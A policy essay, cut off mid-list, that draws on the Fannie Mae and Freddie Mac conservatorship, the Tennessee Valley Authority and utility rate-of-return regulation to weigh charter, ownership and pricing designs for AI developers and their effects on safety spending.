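Congress created a stronger regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, in July 2008. On September 6 the agency placed Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in conservatorship, in which a government agency runs a company without closing it. By then the two companies guaranteed more than half of outstanding American home mortgages, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *The Budgetary Impact of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac*. The Treasury promised enough money to keep them solvent. In return it took senior preferred stock, which ranks ahead of other shares, and the right to buy 79.9% of the ordinary shares for almost nothing.

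Holders of the companies' ordinary bonds received every payment, so the investors who had ignored the warnings in the prospectuses were right. Shares in both companies fell below a dollar. The Treasury eventually put about $191 billion into the companies, and by 2019 they had paid it about $301 billion in dividends.

Taxpayers therefore got back more cash than they had provided. But nobody knew in 2008 that house prices would recover, and private investors would not have taken that risk on the same terms. In 2012 the Treasury changed the terms to take nearly all of the companies' profits. The Supreme Court refused to undo that change in *Collins v. Yellen*, but a jury later awarded damages to shareholders. In July 2026 an appeals court upheld the judgment of about $812 million, and in October it declined a rehearing, according to Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Points To Recent Court Ruling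 And 2027–28 Ownership Review*.

### Did housing goals cause the losses?

Since 1992 the government had required both companies to direct part of their business to low- and moderate-income people and to poorly served neighbourhoods. The main target rose from 42% of the homes they financed in 2000 to 56% in 2008. Peter Wallison, a member of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, argued in his dissent from its report that goals like these caused the crisis. By his count, half of all American mortgages were risky by 2008, and federal agencies and the two companies held or guaranteed over 70% of those.

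The commission's majority blamed the companies' business model and management. In 2005 and 2006, private banks issued more than half of all new mortgage securities, many of them backed by riskier mortgages. Fannie Mae's managers discussed in 2005 whether to keep their standards or follow the market, and they chose to follow it. The company had very little capital to absorb losses, and its regulator could not make it stop buying riskier loans. The majority concluded that the companies made the crisis worse but did not start it, and that the housing goals contributed only marginally to their bad loans.

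Data on individual loans mostly support the majority. Many of the loans on Wallison's list performed far better than those private banks packaged. Among borrowers with credit scores below 660, 6.2% of the two companies' loans were seriously overdue at the end of 2008, compared with 28.3% of privately packaged loans. Fannie Mae's largest losses came from loans that did little for the poor. "Alt-A" mortgages, many of which went to people who had not fully documented their income, made up about a tenth of its single-family business and nearly half of its credit losses in 2008.

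Other researchers compared lending in neighbourhoods just above and just below the goals' cut-offs. A neighbourhood could count towards one of the targets if its typical income was no more than 90% of that of the surrounding area. Neighbourhoods on either side of that line were otherwise much alike, so a difference in lending between them should show the effect of the goal. Neil Bhutta, a Federal Reserve economist, found that the goal increased lending slightly. Andra Ghent, Rubén Hernández-Murillo and Michael Owyang studied subprime loans in California and Florida and found no increase at the cut-offs.

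This method cannot detect whether the companies loosened their standards everywhere to meet the goals, because neighbourhoods on both sides of the line would have changed together. The goals also had an indirect effect through private subprime securities. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought about 40% of new ones in 2004, and some of these purchases counted towards their targets. But the securities also paid well, so it is hard to know how many the companies would have bought without the goals.

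For AI, the most worrying part of this record is the effect of competition. If Anthropic held a charter with a safety mission and began losing customers to a less careful rival, its shareholders would press it to loosen its standards, as Fannie Mae did. The charter would need to impose the same minimum standards on every developer.

### Eighteen years in conservatorship

Officials expected the conservatorship to be temporary, but it has lasted 18 years. In August 2025 the White House was considering selling 5% to 15% of the companies' shares, which could have valued them at $500 billion or more and raised about $30 billion. In June 2026 Trump said he was still considering the sale but that it was "not a rush" (Bloomberg, *Trump Says US Still Weighing Share Sale for Fannie, Freddie*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on October 20 that he expected to tackle the ownership question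 "the next year, the year after" (Mueller, *Trump administration punts on releasing Fannie, Freddie*, 2026). By mid-November, *How the push to privatization fell apart* (Pascus, 2026) was describing the effort as a failure.

One obstacle is the companies' lack of capital. Kaufman (2026), in *Fannie and Freddie Are Staying Put*, puts their combined shortfall at $328 billion, so even if the companies had received all $30 billion from the proposed sale, it would have covered less than a tenth of the shortfall. Another obstacle is the Treasury's claim on the companies. Kaufman values it at $192 billion, roughly what the Treasury put in, while the investor Michael Burry uses about $388 billion. The higher figure reflects profits the companies have kept in recent years, which their agreements with the Treasury add to what it could claim.

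The guarantee is harder to settle. Experts cited in *Trump administration’s plan to spin off mortgage giants Fannie and Freddie* (Delouya, 2026) say that if the government released the companies without one, investors would want higher returns and mortgage rates would probably rise. The government could charge a fee for a guarantee, but borrowers might end up paying that too. Congress let the mortgage market come to depend on an unpriced guarantee and now has no painless way to remove it.

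Conservatorship has also put both companies under close political control. Bill Pulte, whom Trump appointed to run the Federal Housing Finance Agency in 2025, dismissed many of their directors and made himself chairman of both. According to KIOS's *Privatizing Fannie Mae is risky* (2026), federal law bars the agency's director from holding a position at either company, though the agency maintains that he has the authority to do so. In June 2026 Trump made Pulte acting director of national intelligence. A law that let the government take over OpenAI in an emergency would need a deadline for returning or closing the company, and a rule barring its regulator from running it.

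### Is there an implied guarantee for AI companies?

Lucas and Phaup documented Fannie Mae's implied guarantee by showing that it borrowed more cheaply than similar companies. Nobody appears to have done the same for an AI developer, and the current evidence consists of requests, denials and predictions.

In November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government could provide a "backstop" for the company's financing. She later denied seeking a bailout. Blaze Media's *OpenAI wants to make its losses public property* (2026) also cites a letter in which OpenAI urged the White House science office to support AI infrastructure with grants, cost-sharing agreements, loans or loan guarantees. An explicit loan guarantee is safer for taxpayers than an implied one, because federal budget rules require officials to estimate the cost of an explicit guarantee in advance.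 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had an implied guarantee, and the Congressional Budget Office began counting their costs in the federal budget only after the government took them over in 2008.

Blaze Media worries more about a plan, reportedly proposed by OpenAI and other companies, to give the public shares in AI developers, because once the government owns a stake, officials can defend any subsidy as protecting the public's investment. The same objection applies to Sanders's fund, which would lose trillions of dollars if the industry failed.

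AI companies and their suppliers are also increasingly financing one another. Horowitz, in *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, cites the International Monetary Fund's count of 14 such deals since 2023, involving about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt. He expects them to lead to a bailout. But he also reports that insuring $10 million of debt from CoreWeave, a cloud company that Nvidia backs, recently cost about $1.3 million a year. Lenders who expected a federal rescue of CoreWeave would not pay that much for protection. They may still expect the government to rescue a larger company, which could be tested by checking the cost of insuring OpenAI's debt.

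On November 22, 2026, an interviewer asked Bessent whether Nvidia had become so important that its troubles could spread. He said no and pointed to its profits, according to CBS News' *Transcript* (2026). Investors who remember 2008 give such denials little weight, but organised opposition to a bailout might carry more. On the left, Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment*, urge Democrats to refuse any rescue, and Sherer, in *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, wants policymakers to prepare their refusal now. Horowitz, a conservative, also opposes a rescue.

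Developers might instead want protection from lawsuits. RedState's *Are AI Companies Warning Us About AI, or Negotiating With Government?* (2026) speculates that AI companies are seeking a special relationship with the government because one catastrophe could bankrupt them, but it gives no evidence that they have asked for one. A cap on liability would work much like the government's backing of Fannie Mae, since shareholders would keep the gains from a risky model while the public bore any damage above the cap.

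### Charter terms that would avoid the same problems

A clause denying any federal guarantee would not be enough, because Fannie Mae's investors ignored such a statement. Congress could make the denial more believable by withholding the privileges that had signalled support, such as tax exemptions and special treatment of the company's bonds. It could also require a tested plan for receivership. Investors would have more reason to expect losses if the government could keep a hospital's AI service running while OpenAI's shareholders lost everything. If Congress wanted to guarantee that service, it could charge developers for the guarantee and exclude their bondholders from it.

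These terms would not remove the imbalance completely. A developer worth $800 billion that caused $5 trillion of damage could pay for less than a sixth of it, even with no guarantee and no cap on liability. Drafters therefore still need to include safety rules that apply before an accident.

The regulator should be able to tighten those rules without asking Congress. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would not allow this for its coverage thresholds. Funding an AI regulator through fees would protect it from the budget threats that Fannie Mae's lobbyists used, as long as the companies could not negotiate the fees.

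The mission also has to be specific enough to enforce. Fannie Mae was chartered to support the mortgage market and help people with lower incomes, and it could defend almost any purchase on those grounds. That defense was sometimes a good one, as when Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac kept buying mortgages in Texas during a slump in the late 1980s. OpenAI could defend nearly any release under its stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. A prosecutor could more easily enforce a ban on releasing a model that had failed a named test of whether it helps with biological weapons.

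Numerical targets are easier to enforce but also easier to meet without serving their purpose, as Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's purchases of subprime securities showed. If a charter required Anthropic to devote a fifth of its computing power to safety, the company could relabel ordinary product testing as safety work, so examiners would have to look at what that computing power had produced.

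## Using a government-owned corporation, as with the Tennessee Valley Authority

Fannie Mae's shareholders profited from risks that taxpayers bore. Congress can avoid that conflict by creating a government corporation without shareholders, as it did in 1933 with the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA). The TVA now supplies electricity to about 10 million people in seven southeastern states. Even without shareholders, it drifted from its original mission, largely because it came to depend on electricity sales.

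### Why Congress chose to own instead of regulate

A regulator has to find out what a company knows and then make it do things that cost money, while a government that owns the company can do them directly. Private electricity companies saw little profit in running lines to poor farms in the Tennessee Valley, and a company that built a dam could not easily charge downstream towns for flood protection.

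The government already owned a dam and two nitrate factories at Muscle Shoals, Alabama, which it had started building during the First World War to make explosives. Henry Ford tried to acquire them, but Senator George Norris of Nebraska wanted the government to run them. Presidents Coolidge and Hoover blocked Norris's bills to do this. Franklin Roosevelt then asked Congress for a corporation with the power of government and the flexibility of a private business, according to the encyclopedia entry *Tennessee Valley Authority*.

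Roosevelt also wanted TVA to provide a yardstick for judging what private companies charged. The law required TVA to keep full accounts of its power costs, partly to help Congress make policy. Private companies called the comparison unfair because TVA borrowed cheaply, paid no ordinary taxes and could assign part of a dam's cost to flood control.

A government AI developer could serve as a yardstick for safety. If it published the cost and duration of each safety test, a regulator could check claims by OpenAI or Anthropic that they couldn't afford to comply with a rule. The companies would object, as private utilities did with the TVA, that subsidies made the comparison unfair, so the public developer would have to report its subsidies too.

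### A broad mission and an independent board

The U.S. Congress's *Tennessee Valley Authority Act* (1933) lists its purposes as navigation, flood control, reforestation, better use of poor land, farming, industry and national defence. A 1935 amendment required the board to run its dams primarily for navigation and flood control, and to generate power only as far as those purposes allowed. Power sales to factories were to be secondary to sales to homes and farms.

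The board had more freedom than most federal agencies. It could hire outside the civil service, take land by eminent domain and settle its own lawsuits. A later amendment stopped federal auditors from disallowing any expense the board considered necessary. The board still sets its wholesale electricity prices without another regulator's approval. The act forbids political tests in hiring and promoting staff.

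### How electricity came to pay for everything

During the Second World War, aluminium plants needed power for aircraft production, and by 1942 TVA had 12 dams under construction. Kline and Moretti (2013) report in *Local Economic Development, Agglomeration Economies, and the Big Push* that TVA was the country's largest single supplier of electricity by the end of the war. The government's uranium plants then needed far more power than the rivers could provide, so TVA built large coal plants. By the mid-1950s coal supplied more of its electricity than dams did.

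President Eisenhower opposed spending federal money on more TVA power plants. Under a 1959 compromise, TVA could sell bonds to build them, but it had to repay investors entirely from its electricity revenue. It had to charge enough to cover its costs and debts while keeping prices as low as feasible. To protect neighbouring private companies, Congress also confined TVA roughly to the area it already served. TVA could therefore grow only by selling more electricity in the same region, and it encouraged households to use electric heating.

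TVA expected demand to keep rising quickly and planned 17 nuclear reactors. In 1979 Congress doubled its debt limit to $30 billion, mainly for nuclear construction. Demand grew much more slowly than forecast, and TVA abandoned many of the projects (TVA Office of the Inspector General, *History, Status, and Alternatives*, 2011). It eventually finished seven reactors, the last in 2016. Its debt and similar obligations peaked at more than $27 billion in 1996. The next year it planned to halve its debt within a decade, but by 2003 it had cut these obligations by less than $1 billion because it had spent the money on higher operating and construction costs. TVA's customers paid for the abandoned reactors because it had no shareholders, who at a private utility might have borne some of the loss.

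Congress phased out its payments for TVA's environmental and economic development work by 1999. The U.S. Code section *Essential stewardship activities* requires TVA to fund the essential part of that work from sources such as user fees, savings and suspended bonuses. The Congressional Research Service's 2013 report *Privatizing the Tennessee Valley Authority* describes TVA as "now essentially a power generation company".

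The source of revenue explains much of this change. Neglecting electricity sales could cause TVA to default, whereas neglecting reforestation risked little more than criticism. TVA was already mainly a power company when the 1959 law passed, however, so the law did not start the change. TVA's work also narrowed partly because it had succeeded. In 2013 the Obama administration argued that TVA had achieved its original objectives and proposed a review that might have led to its sale. Flood control has survived partly because the dams that hold back water also generate power.

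### Who benefited from the farming and industrial programmes

The sociologist Philip Selznick studied TVA's farming programme during the Second World War and published *TVA and the Grass Roots* in 1949. TVA's leaders had promised to work through local institutions, and they handed the programme to the state agricultural colleges. The colleges' advisers worked closely with the American Farm Bureau Federation, a lobby dominated by better-off farmers.

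Selznick called this co-optation, which means bringing outsiders into an organisation's decision-making to stop them from threatening it. The colleges and the Farm Bureau defended TVA in Congress and in return gained influence over matters well beyond fertiliser. TVA gave up a plan to keep wide strips of public land around its reservoirs, and it sided with the colleges against other New Deal agencies, including one that helped poor farmers. Black farmers and Black colleges had little part in the programme.

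This study covers one programme and cannot show whether TVA would have survived without these allies. But it identifies a danger that public ownership does not remove. A government AI developer would need chips from Nvidia, data centres from Amazon or Microsoft, and researchers from private laboratories. If it gave those companies seats on its committees to win their support, they could shape its safety policy too.

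Kline and Moretti measured TVA's effects on jobs by comparing its 163 counties with similar counties elsewhere, including some in six regions where Congress had considered creating authorities like TVA but never did. Those regions make a good comparison because political disputes, more than economic differences, kept them from getting an authority.

| Period | Farm jobs, compared with similar counties | Factory jobs, compared with similar counties |
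|---|---|---|
| 1940–1960, when most federal money arrived | Grew about 11 to 12 percentage points faster per decade | Grew about 10 to 12 points faster per decade |
| 1960–2000, after TVA became self-financing | Grew about 13 to 16 points slower per decade | Grew about 3 points faster per decade |

The gains in farm jobs disappeared after the subsidies ended. Factory jobs kept growing, probably because manufacturers benefit from being near one another. Factory wages hardly changed, but factories paid more than farms, so the region's income rose. Kline and Moretti estimate the programme's long-run national benefits at $23.8 billion and its costs at $17.3 billion. Nearly all of the national benefit came directly from the new infrastructure, because losses elsewhere cancelled out the gains from clustering factories in the valley.

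These estimates are good evidence that the investment paid off, but weaker evidence for government ownership, because Congress might have achieved similar results by subsidising private companies to build the same dams and roads.

### The Kingston spill and the reactor shutdowns

On December 22, 2008, a dike collapsed at TVA's Kingston coal plant in Tennessee and released about 5.4 million cubic yards of wet coal ash, which covered some 300 acres and spread into nearby rivers. Mother Jones' *How Trump appointees derailed a clean energy future* (2026) calls the spill the largest industrial spill in American history. The cleanup cost more than $1 billion. More than 200 workers later sued TVA's cleanup contractor over illnesses they blamed on the ash, and the contractor settled in 2023.

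TVA's inspector general found in 2009 that managers had received warnings about the ash ponds for years but had not put the ponds under its dam safety programme. TVA had the engineers to prevent the ponds' failure and no shareholders demanding dividends. But it had a duty to keep electricity cheap, and safer ash storage would have cost more. Private ownership did not reliably prevent spills either, as shareholder-owned Duke Energy spilled coal ash into a North Carolina river in 2014.

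TVA also had serious problems with its reactors. In 1975 a worker checking for air leaks with a candle at its Browns Ferry plant in Alabama started a fire that disabled safety equipment. In 1985 TVA shut down all five of its licensed reactors because of safety concerns. None restarted until 1988, after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was satisfied with the repairs. By contrast, coal ash had no comparable federal regulator before the Kingston spill. A government AI developer should therefore need the same outside approval as Anthropic or Google, even if Congress trusts its motives.

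### Presidential control of the board

TVA's directors have never been fully independent of the president. Roosevelt dismissed the first chairman, Arthur Morgan, in 1938 after a feud among the board's three members. The board now has nine part-time members, whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent for staggered five-year terms. At least seven must live in TVA's region.

In 2025 Trump dismissed three TVA directors appointed by President Biden, which left the board without the five members it needed to do business. The Senate confirmed four of Trump's nominees on December 18, according to T&D World's *TVA Appoints Four New Members to its Board of Directors*. On February 11, 2026, the board held its first meeting with a quorum in nearly a year. It voted unanimously to keep its two largest coal plants open, remove renewable energy from its priorities and end its diversity programmes.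 Tom Rice, a TVA vice president, began his recommendation on coal by thanking Trump for making it possible, as WKMS's *After Trump's shakeup, TVA board votes to keep coal burning* (2026) reported.

Supporters say TVA needs the coal plants because demand is growing quickly. Newsmax's *Majority Trump-Appointee Board Means TVA in Good Hands* (2026) argues that no replacement due in the next several years could match their output. But TVA's own 2025 plan had called for closing both plants, Kingston and Cumberland, citing Kingston's high cost and poor condition. A coal unit at Cumberland also failed in a January storm. Growing demand is a reason to delay closing a plant, but it does not explain as well why the board also dropped renewable energy, which adds to supply.

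At the same meeting, the board let xAI, Elon Musk's company, double the power it takes from the grid. This may have been an ordinary business decision, but if a government AI developer had to ration computing power, people would suspect favouritism whenever it served one of the president's allies.

TVA's chief executive, Don Moul, retired in April, and in November the board gave the job permanently to Mike Skaggs, who made Rice president (Everett, 2026, *Browns Ferry veteran Mike Skaggs named permanent CEO of TVA*). Four of Trump's nominees to the board reportedly gave money to Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and other Republicans while the Senate was considering their nominations (Bose, 2026, *Blackburn Took Campaign Gifts From TVA Board Nominees While Backing Their Candidacies*). The donations do not prove that anyone bought a seat. Trump sent the Senate another nominee, Nelwyn Inman,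 on December 3 (White House, 2026, *Nominations Sent to the Senate*).

A president who replaced most of a government-owned AI developer's board could reverse its safety policy at a single meeting, or have its model answer political questions in his favour. This is a risk even though voters might reasonably want an elected president to set a public company's direction.

### What would pay for a government AI developer

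Proposals for public AI differ in how much the government would run. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to reach AGI. The Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which Trump launched a year later, is building a scientific AI platform with the national laboratories. El-Sayed and Sanders favour different forms of public ownership. *The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025) compares nine governments that are building AI infrastructure, some through private contractors and others through public services that compete with private ones.

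Each way of paying for a government developer would reward different behaviour.

| Source of money | What it would reward | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly appropriations | Pleasing the president and powerful members of Congress | Appropriate money for several years at once |
| Sales of access to models | Winning customers and releasing models quickly | Require an outside regulator's approval for releases |
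| Bonds repaid from sales | Keeping models on sale despite safety concerns | Borrow from the Treasury and allow delayed payments |
| Military contracts | Military abilities and secrecy | Limit their share of the budget |
| A levy on private developers | Growth of the companies that pay it | Fix the rate in the statute |

Congress would probably be tempted to make the developer support itself, as it did with TVA. TVA received about $20 billion in federal appropriations between 1934 and 2000, in 2000 dollars. By comparison, the Hamiltonian Journal's *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition* cites a projection that OpenAI alone would spend $115 billion from 2024 to 2029.

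Debt would put more pressure on an AI developer than on TVA. If each borrowed $100 billion at 5% interest, TVA could repay it over 50 years, the longest term allowed for its bonds, at about $5.5 billion a year. AI chips may be obsolete in five years, and repaying the developer's loan over that period would cost about $23 billion a year. If the developer withdrew its main model for six months because of a safety problem, it could lose half a year's sales while the payments continued. Congress has let TVA postpone certain payments to the Treasury for up to two years because of drought or poor business. A similar clause for safety pauses would help only if the developer owed the money to the Treasury rather than to private investors.

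It would probably be safest to fund a public developer for several years at a time and bar it from selling its models. It could then study dangerous behaviour, develop tests and publish its costs without needing customers. But it would have little direct effect on OpenAI or Google unless a regulator made them use its tests.

Benson Pham, a recent graduate writing in the *Hamiltonian Journal*, rejects state control in favour of a federally chartered consortium. Companies would match the government's money and hold most of the board seats, and Congress would have to renew the consortium every five years. It would fund shared research, including alignment research, but could not develop its own AGI products, which would remove the pressure to sell. But Pham also wants the consortium to build political support among the states, universities and defence districts that receive its money, much as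 Selznick described at TVA. Those allies would have a reason to oppose any safety pause that interrupted their funding.

A government developer should also be open to lawsuits from people it harms. TVA's founding act allows it to sue and be sued. In *Thacker v. TVA* (2019), a man sued after his boat struck a power line that TVA workers were raising from a river. The Supreme Court held that when TVA acts commercially, it can be sued much as a private company can. Without a sue-and-be-sued clause, a hospital harmed by a government model might be less likely to win compensation than one harmed by ChatGPT.

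## Setting allowed profits, and what that does to investment and safety spending

The Tennessee Valley Authority sets its own electricity prices, but about three quarters of American customers buy power from shareholder-owned companies, whose prices a state commission approves. Few AI proposals would copy that system, but any that did would affect safety as well as prices, because the system usually lets a company profit from buying equipment but not from paying staff.

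### How a rate case sets prices

Under rate-of-return regulation, the regulator first works out how much money the company needs in a year:

Required revenue = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (allowed return × rate base)

Operating costs include wages, fuel and repairs. Depreciation spreads the price of each asset over its useful life, and the rate base shrinks as the company collects it. The company recovers these costs dollar for dollar, so its investors are supposed to profit only from the allowed return on the rate base. The regulator then divides the total allowed revenue by expected sales to get a price.

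A rate case usually begins when the company asks for higher prices. The company submits its costs for a "test year", a 12-month period in the past or future that represents the years the new prices will be in effect. Consumer groups can challenge the figures, and the regulator removes any cost it considers imprudent.

The hardest question is what return to allow. *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited* (Dunkle Werner and Jarvis 2025) explains that utilities typically raise about half their money from lenders and half from shareholders. The regulator can look up the interest on the debt, but nobody has promised shareholders a fixed payment. Each side therefore presents financial models to estimate the return shareholders need, and the regulator chooses a figure from estimates that often differ widely. If debt costs 5% and the regulator allows shareholders 10%, the overall return on the rate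 base is 7.5%. The constitutional right to a fair return limits how low the regulator can go.

The new price stays in force until the next rate case, often three years or more later. Economists call this delay regulatory lag.

### Why a regulated company may buy too much capital

*Behavior of the Firm Under Regulatory Constraint* (Averch and Johnson, 1962) shows how a limit on the rate of return can lead a monopoly to produce inefficiently, and applies the model to telephone and telegraph companies.

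Suppose a company uses capital *K* and labour *L* to earn revenue *R*. Workers cost *w* each, investors require a return of *r* on capital, and the regulator allows a return of *s*, which is higher than *r*. The company wants to maximise its profit:

*R* − *wL* − *rK*

The regulator limits what it may earn on its capital:

*R* − *wL* ≤ *sK*

When the company reaches this limit, *R* − *wL* equals *sK*, and its profit is (*s* − *r*)*K*. It can increase that profit only by owning more capital.

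To find how far the company will go, let λ be the extra profit it would make if the regulator relaxed the limit by one dollar. In this model λ lies between 0 and 1. Write *R*ₖ for the revenue that one more dollar of capital brings in each year and *R*ₗ for the revenue from one more worker. The conditions for maximum profit are:

*R*ₗ = *w*

*R*ₖ = *r* − λ(*s* − *r*) / (1 − λ)

Like an unregulated company, the company hires workers until the last one brings in just enough revenue to cover their wage. But because the allowed return, *s*, is greater than the cost of capital, *r*, it keeps buying capital after the return on it has fallen below *r*. If investors require 8%, the regulator allows 10% and λ is 0.5, the company keeps buying until its last dollar of capital brings in only 6 cents a year. It could produce the same output more cheaply with less capital and more labour.

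The company would rather buy machines that replace workers than useless equipment, since the savings leave room under the limit for still more capital. It does not necessarily produce more than an unregulated monopoly would.

Averch and Johnson also found that such a company may expand into other regulated markets at a loss and drive out competitors with lower costs, because the added capital raises the total profit it is allowed to earn. An AI developer could do the same by selling cloud computing below cost if the regulator counted the extra data centres in the developer's rate base, but structural separation would prevent this.

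The result holds only if the allowed return exceeds the cost of capital. If the two are equal, the company gains nothing from extra capital and has no reason to prefer one mix of inputs over another. If the allowed return is below the cost of capital, the company will avoid investing. If it is higher than even an unregulated monopoly would earn, the limit has no effect.

Critics of the model object that regulators do not enforce the profit limit continuously. Regulators set a price that holds until the next rate case, and the company keeps whatever it saves in the meantime. The economist Alfred Kahn argued in 1971 that this lag leads many utilities to cut costs between cases. Regulators can also refuse to let a company charge customers for a plant they think it did not need, which makes overbuilding risky. The lag can therefore encourage companies to spend less even as the capital bias encourages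 them to build more, and the lag may be the greater danger to safety.

### An invented AI developer

The figures in this example are invented. A developer owns $100 billion of chips and data centres, which make up its rate base. The regulator allows it a 10% return on that base, or $10 billion a year, and its investors require 8%. It spends $15 billion a year on operating costs, including a $1 billion payroll for safety staff. Annual depreciation is $20 billion and taxes are $3 billion, so its required revenue is 15 + 20 + 3 + 10, or $48 billion.

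If the developer buys another $10 billion of computing and the regulator adds it to the rate base, the allowed return rises by $1 billion a year. Financing the purchase costs only $800 million a year, so shareholders gain $200 million a year. That gain shrinks as the equipment depreciates, which gives the developer a reason to keep buying. Unnecessary computing wastes money, as an unnecessary substation does at an electric utility, but the developer could also use it to train a more dangerous model.

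The developer earns no profit on its $1 billion safety payroll, because customers repay only the cost. But if it cuts the payroll by $300 million just after a rate case, its prices stay the same and it keeps the savings, which come to $900 million before tax over three years. It could rehire people in time for the next test year, or let the regulator treat $700 million as the normal payroll. It would also keep the savings from cutting sales staff, but it would soon lose customers, whereas customers may never notice fewer safety tests.

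Changing the accounting rules changes these incentives.

| Decision | Accounting rule | Yearly gain to shareholders |
|---|---|---|
| Buy $10 billion of computing for training | Add to rate base | $200 million |
| Buy $10 billion of computing for safety tests | Add to rate base | $200 million |
| Keep the $1 billion safety payroll | Operating cost | None |
| Keep the $1 billion safety payroll | Add to rate base and recover over five years | $20 million at first, rising to $60 million |
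| Cut the safety payroll by $300 million | Operating cost, not tracked | $300 million until the next rate case |
| Cut the safety payroll by $300 million | Tracked, with unspent money refunded | None |

Adding safety facilities and salaries to the rate base makes them as attractive to the developer as other capital. The gain from salaries reaches $60 million because, after five years, the rate base includes $3 billion of past payroll that customers have not yet repaid. But the developer could still save cash between rate cases by dismissing safety staff whose salaries are already included in its prices. Only a separate account, with unspent money refunded, removes that incentive.

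Tracking, however, rewards spending whether or not the work is good. A developer that cannot keep the savings has little reason to look for a cheaper test that works equally well.

### Evidence on capital and costs

Early tests of the Averch-Johnson model compared the mix of capital, fuel and labour at power plants with the cheapest mix for the same output. Léon Courville and Robert Spann each reported in 1974 that American utilities used too much capital, but William Boyes found no such effect two years later. McKay (1978) pointed out that researchers first had to reconcile a simple model with how the industry worked. A plant lasts for decades, for example, so a mix that looks wasteful today may have been sensible at the fuel prices its owner expected. According to Dunkle Werner and Jarvis, economists have generally considered the evidence for the effect "quite weak".

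Dunkle Werner and Jarvis studied four decades of rate cases from all the major American electricity and gas utilities. They estimated the return shareholders would have required, mainly from a standard model that relates a share's return to its risk, and compared it with the return regulators allowed. They found that the allowed return on equity was one to five percentage points too high over the past three decades. When the gap for a given utility widened by one percentage point, its capital grew by 3–4%. A later version of the paper (Dunkle Werner and Jarvis 2026) puts the increase at 2–4%.

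This finding is better evidence that generous returns attract investment than it is for the 1962 model. In that model, a lower allowed return leads to more capital, as long as it stays above the cost of capital, because the company has to spread its earnings over a larger base to stay within the limit. In a real rate case, the regulator raises prices to pay for new equipment, so a higher return makes each purchase more attractive. Something else may also have raised both returns and investment, and the two economists found no outside source of variation they trusted to settle the question.

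Excessive returns cost utility customers an estimated $7 billion a year, with a range of $3 billion to $11 billion. Most of this is overpayment on capital the utilities would have owned anyway. A drafter can therefore do more to lower customers' bills by setting the return correctly than by catching unnecessary projects.

Utilities also choose when to file a new rate case, and they wait longer when the existing return is favourable. As a result, allowed returns rise quickly when interest rates rise but fall slowly when rates fall. An AI regulator could counter this delay by updating the return automatically each year. Regulators also often round the return to a whole number, even though a fraction of a point can be worth millions of dollars. The American Economic Liberties Project's *Rate of Return Equals Cost of Capital* (2025) proposes setting the return equal to the cost of capital, which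 would remove the bonus for owning more assets. But the regulator can only estimate that cost, and if its estimate is too low, the company will struggle to finance projects that customers need.

Cost regulation can also raise the prices utilities pay for inputs other than capital. In the late 1990s, some states made utilities sell their power plants or transfer them to unregulated affiliates. *When Does Regulation Distort Costs?* (Cicala 2014) compared the change in fuel costs at these plants with the change at similar plants nearby that stayed regulated. Deregulation lowered the price the plants paid for coal by 12%, saving about $1 billion a year, but did not lower the price they paid for natural gas.

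Cicala's explanation is that gas trades at public prices, whereas utilities buy coal under confidential contracts and each plant needs a particular kind. Regulators could not easily tell whether a coal price was reasonable, so managers who could pass the cost on to customers had little reason to bargain. An AI regulator would face a similar problem. It could check what OpenAI paid for electricity, but would find it much harder to judge the price in a confidential contract for custom chips or the salary of a star researcher.

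The study also contains some evidence of the capital bias. To meet limits on sulphur pollution, a plant could switch to cleaner coal or install a scrubber, which removes sulphur from the smoke and can cost more than a quarter as much as the plant itself. Regulated plants were more likely than deregulated ones to buy scrubbers. Politics may also have raised costs. In coal-producing states, deregulated plants that had burned local coal increased their purchases from other states by about 25% compared with similar regulated plants.

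### Reactor safety after price regulation ended

After the electricity reforms, utilities sold about half of America's commercial nuclear reactors to independent companies. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared changes at those reactors with changes at reactors that utilities kept, and found that safety improved after the sales and the reactors produced more electricity. This is evidence against the idea that price regulation protects safety by giving companies enough money for it, because safety should then have declined when the regulation ended.

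In a summary for LSE (2014), Hausman reported fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions, and lower radiation doses for workers. She cautioned that the estimates are noisy because unsafe events are rare. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, re-examined emergency shutdowns, a main measure of safety. After correcting what they considered errors in the data and method, they found a much smaller improvement, which was not statistically significant when they excluded 2008 and 2009.

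Both studies are evidence against the fear that reactors became less safe, but they leave it uncertain whether safety improved. Neither provides much evidence about the risk of a meltdown, which is far rarer than the events in their data. Airline safety kept improving after Congress ended price control.

An independent reactor owner loses money from the same faults that worry safety inspectors, because a reactor that shuts down unexpectedly sells no electricity. An AI developer may lack this incentive, since a model that could help someone design a weapon may still sell well. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also supervised all the reactors, whoever owned them, so the studies compare ways of setting prices rather than regulation with no regulation.

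### PG&E's pipeline spending before San Bruno

On September 9, 2010, a gas pipeline owned by Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) exploded in San Bruno, California, killing eight people and destroying 38 homes. Federal investigators blamed a badly welded section of pipe installed in 1956 and an inspection programme that failed to find it. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulated PG&E's rates, had approved money for the safety of the system.

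Accountants disagreed about how much of that money PG&E spent. The commission's safety staff argued in the *Opening Brief of the Consumer Protection and Safety Division* (2013) that between 1997 and 2010 the gas transmission business spent $156.5 million less than its prices allowed for. PG&E's expert calculated that it spent $304 million more. Brattle's *Analysis of Actual Pipeline Expenditures*, a summary by consultants who worked on the case, also says that spending equalled or exceeded the authorised amounts and criticises the staff's audit.

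The figures differ so much because the CPUC had approved a series of settlements that mostly fixed total revenue without stating how much was for maintenance or new pipe, so the experts had to infer the authorised amounts from old forecasts. The CPUC had stated the amounts only in 2004, and both experts found that PG&E underspent by about $70 million that year.

Other facts are less dependent on these inferences. According to the staff's brief:

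- both sides agreed that the business had earned over $400 million more than its allowed return;
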